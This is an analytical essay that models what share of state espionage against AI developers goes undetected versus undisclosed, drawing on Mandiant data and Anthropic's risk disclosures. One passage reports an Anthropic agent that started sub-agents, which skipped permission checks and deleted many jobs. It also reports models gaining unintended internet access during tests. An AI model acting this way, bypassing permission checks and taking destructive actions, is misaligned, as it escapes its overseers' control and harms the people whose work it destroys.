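Suppose there were *N* intrusions. The victims detected *Nd* of them, and the public learned of *Ndp*. That leaves *N* − *Ndp* = *N*(1 − *dp*) intrusions missing from the public record. The victims know about *Nd* − *Ndp* = *Nd*(1 − *p*) of these. Dividing what the victims know by everything that is missing gives the share of non-public intrusions that the victim knows of:

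*d*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *dp*)

*N* cancels out, so the split does not depend on how many intrusions there were.

| Detection rate (*d*) | Share known to victims if *p* = 0.02 | If *p* = 0.1 | If *p* = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 47% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 78% | 73% |

When companies disclose few of the intrusions they detect, the undisclosed share of the missing record is close to *d*. The difference is *dp*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *dp*), which never exceeds three percentage points when *p* is 0.1. So even if AI companies almost never disclose the espionage they detect, estimating this share still requires an estimate of how often they detect it.

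The public count, *K*, is not enough to determine how many of the missing intrusions were undisclosed rather than undetected, because *K* = *Ndp* has three unknowns. The number that victims detected but did not disclose is *K*(1 − *p*)/*p*, and the number that nobody detected is *K*(1 − *d*)/(*dp*). If one case is public and *p* is 0.1, victims have kept nine others quiet, whatever *d* is. But the number of undetected intrusions is 40 if *d* is 0.2, and two or three if *d* is 0.8.

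For confirmed thefts of an AI developer's research by a foreign state, *K* is zero, and those formulas no longer help. Another calculation can still estimate how many such thefts companies could have detected without any becoming public. If they detected *m*, and each had the same independent chance *p* of becoming public, the chance that none did is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. With *p* at 0.1, that chance stays above 5 per cent until *m* passes 28. Past espionage campaigns suggest that *p* lies between 2 per cent and about a third, which puts the limit at the same 5 per cent threshold between 148 detected thefts for the lowest *p* and seven for the highest. The lack of public cases is therefore compatible with many detected but undisclosed thefts, and it sets no limit on the number of undetected ones.

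### How long spies go unnoticed

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reports each year on the break-ins it investigates. In the 2025 cases in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims found the first evidence themselves 52 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent a year earlier. Outsiders told them in 34 per cent of cases, and the attackers did in the other 14 per cent.

Spies do not announce themselves, so this estimate excludes intrusions that the attackers revealed to the victim. Victims found about 60 per cent of the remaining intrusions themselves (52 ÷ 86). The same calculation for ransomware alone gives 73 per cent, so the figure for all other intrusions, including espionage, must be below 60 per cent. At least two in five victims of those other intrusions therefore learned of the intruder only because somebody else told them.

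Spies also stay hidden much longer than other intruders. The median time between break-in and discovery was 14 days across all cases but 122 days for espionage. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment, averaged 393 days. Much of this equipment cannot run ordinary security software. Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026* that investigators may struggle to confirm an attacker was ever there because the equipment stores so little data.

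All these figures cover only intrusions that somebody found and Mandiant investigated. The percentages could be the same whether companies found 100 intrusions out of 110 or 100 out of 1,000.

The median of 122 days might seem to show that companies do catch most spies, only slowly. A simple model shows why it doesn't. Suppose every spy stays for *T* days and then leaves for good, and the victim has the same small chance of finding the spy on each of those days. If λ is the daily rate of discovery, the share of spies found before they leave is

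*d* = 1 − e^(−λ*T*)

Half of these discoveries happen by the median day, *m*, so 1 − e^(−λ*m*) = *d*/2. Taking logarithms of both equations and dividing one by the other gives

*T* = *m* × ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *d*/2)

With *m* set at 122 days, very different detection rates fit the same median:

| Share of spies detected (*d*) | How long spies would have to stay (*T*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 251 days |
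| 50% | 294 days |
| 80% | 384 days |

A median detection time of 122 days means that companies miss nine in ten spies if spies usually leave after about eight months, but only one in five if they usually stay for a little over a year. Nobody knows how long undetected spies stay. The median is even harder to interpret because spies' stays vary in length and some victims find traces after the spy has gone.

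Late discovery also affects disclosure, because many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. A company that finds a spy on day 122 has lost its records of the first 32 days, and one that takes 393 days has lost about the first ten months. Mandiant warns that a company in this position may have to assume the worst and disclose it. That is plausible for customer records, but if the spy was after research, the company's lawyers could just as easily conclude from the missing evidence that nothing material happened. Poor logs can therefore lower *p* as well as *d*.

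### Whether AI companies could see a state attacker

Anthropic has been unusually frank about the limits of its security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company designed its protections for model weights to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no leading developer can currently meet the higher standard of protecting against those attackers too.

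Outside assessments broadly agree, including the security reviews that rated Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three out of five. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites work by Nevo and colleagues suggesting that it could take many years to secure weights against the most capable states. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers, "and eventually state-level actors".

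These assessments are mostly about keeping spies out, but a company that fails to keep them out might still notice them. Anthropic's controls include two-person approval for access to weights, central monitoring for unusual activity and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The speed limits make it much easier to catch someone copying weights, because the copying takes longer. With invented figures of one terabyte of weights and a limit of 10 megabits per second, it would take 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 800,000 seconds, or more than nine days. A one-megabyte research memo would take less than a second at the same speed. The detection rate should therefore be much higher for stolen weights than for stolen research. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these controls work, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls it listed.

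Anthropic has not always noticed problems in its own systems promptly. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during tests, and that it did not notice until it reviewed the records after OpenAI's incident. In another case, Anthropic was not logging an employee's AI use when the employee gave an agent a task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic found out only because of the deletion and had no monitoring record of what the agent had been trying to do.

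Both failures involved the company's own AI models, and Anthropic may watch for outside intruders more closely. But the deletion shows that detection can depend heavily on visible damage, which a spy who copies files doesn't cause. Anthropic also needed an outsider's tip to discover that contractors were misusing its models. Its monitoring did catch part of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it. This happened after the company had expanded its security work in 2026, so *d* is probably higher now than in 2023 or 2024.

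Anthropic's openness may make it look worse than developers that publish less. thezvi gives it credit for revealing failures it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that it is not leaving out the worst ones. Anthropic's own *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security among the areas where the company must improve its preparedness "quickly and dramatically".

### Three explanations for the short list

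The view that spies are getting in unnoticed has the most vocal supporters. Lindner, a security specialist, holds a strong version of it and told Fortune that China must already have got into Mythos. Lee (2026) argues more generally in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

The best argument for this view is that many past victims did not detect their intruders on their own. Most victims of the SolarWinds campaign learned of it only after FireEye exposed it, and the ninth telecoms company hit by Salt Typhoon needed the government's help to find its intruders. AI companies may have better security than many of these victims, but they concede that they could not keep out the best state hackers.

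This view can explain any amount of silence, so it needs independent evidence. Lee's argument about AI is also hard to confirm from past cases. Mandiant found that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organisational failures, but its figures end in December 2025, before developers had models as good at hacking as Mythos.

Other people suspect that companies know more than they admit. Kolochenko, the cybersecurity lawyer, thought it quite possible that the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI was not the only one. The strongest argument for this view is that silence is usually legal and does companies little harm. The three listed companies in the 2014 indictment had told investors nothing, and OpenAI did not disclose the 2023 intrusion, although its executives did not suspect a foreign government. But for undisclosed cases to make up most of the missing record,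 companies would have to detect more than half of all intrusions by spies, which is hard to reconcile with what they say about their own defences.

The remaining possibility is that spies have seldom broken into AI developers. This view has no obvious advocates, and few people in the field would consider it likely. The best argument for it is that distillation reduces the need for break-ins. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in their joint advisory that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' AI strategy, and that distillation saves these companies a great deal of time and money.

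But distillation copies only what a model can do for its users. It does not reveal unreleased models or what researchers plan to try next, and intelligence agencies have reasons to want both. Distillation may also become less effective. In tests described by ai.rud.is, Anthropic's defences clearly reduced how much a copied model improved at coding and hacking. Anthropic expects that as developers close the easier routes, through such defences and stricter checks on customers, stealing the weights will look more worthwhile. If that happens, a low *N* up to now would be a poor guide to the next few years.

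### Testing the explanations against the record

The three explanations predict different things, although the differences are smaller than they first appear.

| Evidence | If most are undetected | If most are kept quiet | If there are few | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks by staff | Rare, because staff do not know | Several over the years | Rare | One, about OpenAI in 2023 |
| Indictments of foreign hackers | Victims learn of the theft from investigators | Victims already knew | Rare | None for a break-in at an AI developer |
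| Later company filings | Old intrusions that the company has only just found | Old intrusions that the company had judged immaterial | Nothing to report | No such intrusion in summaries of Anthropic's filing |
| Statements by intelligence agencies | Warnings about intrusions that companies missed | Totals far above the public count | Emphasis on other methods | Emphasis on distillation |

Leaks are the best test of whether companies have kept many detected intrusions quiet, and there has been only one in nearly four years. If developers had detected dozens of state thefts and, like OpenAI, told their staff, more would probably have leaked. A smaller number of thefts known only to a few executives, lawyers and investigators could much more easily have stayed secret.

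The lack of indictments means little so far. The hacking in the 2014 indictment began in 2006, and at that pace, a break-in that began in 2023 would not lead to charges until 2031. Prosecutors also may not want to reveal how they identified a foreign spy. They charged Linwei Ding much faster, but he was in the United States, where they could arrest him.

Company filings are a weak test for now, since few specialised AI developers have had to prepare them. Zhou notes that in its filing, Anthropic acknowledges past failures to comply with export controls, which it had voluntarily disclosed. A company willing to mention those failures might also have mentioned a serious theft by a foreign state if it knew of one, but it could still have left out a smaller theft as immaterial.

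The agencies' focus on distillation is only weak evidence that break-ins are few. They wrote the advisory to warn about distillation, so they had no particular reason to discuss break-ins in it. An agency watching a spy inside a company's network would also avoid saying so in public.

The record counts most clearly against the idea that AI developers have detected many serious state thefts and hidden nearly all of them. It barely helps distinguish undetected espionage from rare espionage, because companies and their staff would be silent in either case. Other evidence makes undetected espionage more likely, since governments have a strong motive to break in and the companies admit that they cannot stop the most capable attackers.

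### A low, middle and high estimate

The formula needs only *d* and *p*. The values below are for intrusions by state spies at leading AI developers, and each involves some guesswork.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (*d*) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Disclosure rate (*p*) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The low value for *d* is based on the SolarWinds campaign, which was exposed by one of about 100 victim companies. That alone would suggest a rate of 1 per cent, but the estimate uses 10 per cent because some other victims may have noticed something, AI developers have strong security teams, and outsiders sometimes warn a victim.

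The high value comes from treating Mandiant's figures as if they covered all intrusions, including those that nobody found. Companies would then detect 52 per cent themselves. If outsiders told them about 34 per cent of the rest, *d* would be 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.34 = 0.68, or about 0.7. This estimate is generous because spies are harder to find than the average intruder.

No source gives a middle value. An estimate of 0.3 reflects how long spies stay hidden and the gaps Anthropic has admitted, but also allows for recent improvements in its monitoring. Estimates of 0.2 or 0.4 would also be easy to defend.

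The values for *p* span the range from past espionage campaigns, with a middle value in the lower half.

| | *p* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.1 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| *d* = 0.3 | 30% | 28% | 22% |
| *d* = 0.7 | 70% | 68% | 61% |

The middle estimate is that victims know of 28 per cent of the non-public intrusions, with a low estimate of 7 per cent and a high estimate of 70 per cent. In the middle estimate, only the spies and perhaps an intelligence agency know of the other 72 per cent.

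The estimate depends far more on the detection rate, *d*, than on the disclosure rate, *p*. With *p* at 0.1, moving *d* from its low to its high value raises the estimate from 9 to 68 per cent. Moving *p* across its whole range, with *d* at 0.3, changes it by only about seven percentage points. Better evidence about how often companies disclose the intrusions they detect would therefore do little to improve the estimate.

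Secrecy matters much more for the total number of intrusions, which is *K*/(*dp*). If we count the 2023 theft at OpenAI as the single public case, the middle values imply about 33 intrusions: one public, nine that companies detected but did not disclose, and 23 that they never detected. But the total could be as low as four (with *d* at 0.7 and *p* at 0.33) or as high as 500 (with *d* at 0.1 and *p* at 0.02). A single case cannot support a useful estimate, especially when the hacker may not have been a spy.

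The split between undisclosed and undetected thefts also differs by kind of theft. Suppose companies detect 70 per cent of thefts of model weights and 20 per cent of thefts of research, and disclose a tenth of the thefts they detect. Of the thefts missing from the public record, they would then know about 68 per cent of the weight thefts but only 18 per cent of the research thefts, and the rest would be undetected. Weight thefts could still be very rare, since a spy has to get past more controls to steal weights.

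### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from a government that got into the spies' own servers, as the FBI did with the Hive ransomware gang. The government could list the AI companies the spies had broken into and ask each one whether it already knew about the intrusion.

Suppose the list had 20 intrusions and the victims had already detected six. The best estimate of *d* would be 6 ÷ 20 = 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 52 per cent. With *p* at 0.1, victims would then know about between 14 and 49 per cent of the non-public intrusions. That range is still wide, but much narrower than 7 to 70 per cent. The estimate might be too high, because spies who let a government into their servers are probably careless in other ways too, which would make them easier for victims to detect.

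Agencies may already have some of this information, because they can compare reports from several companies and AI developers send them some intelligence directly. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers people misusing its models to attack others, says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. To help separate undisclosed intrusions from undetected ones, an agency would have to publish both a total and the number of victims who knew before the agency told them.

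Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, and its filings as a public company would offer a slower way to tell undisclosed intrusions from undetected ones. Once Item 1.05 applies to the company, the dates in any filing about espionage will matter more than the filing itself. A report of an intrusion that Anthropic had discovered in 2025 would be evidence of earlier silence, while a report of one that began in 2025 but had only just been discovered would be evidence of poor detection. Several years with no filing would be weak evidence either way, because the company could have judged any theft immaterial.

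California's first annual summary under SB 53, due from January 1, 2027, will probably not help distinguish the three explanations. Because of the act's condition about death or injury, the total would be zero or close to it under all three. The definition in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would produce a more useful count because it has no such condition. That count would still include only detected thefts, so it could improve estimates of *p* but not of *d*.

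Former employees can reveal that a company hid an intrusion, as the Times's sources did, but they cannot report one that the company never found. Former security staff could still provide evidence about *d*, because they would know how long the company kept its logs, which systems it did not monitor, and how often its own test attackers got in unnoticed. Consistent accounts of such details from several developers would narrow the estimate more than another leak about a single theft.
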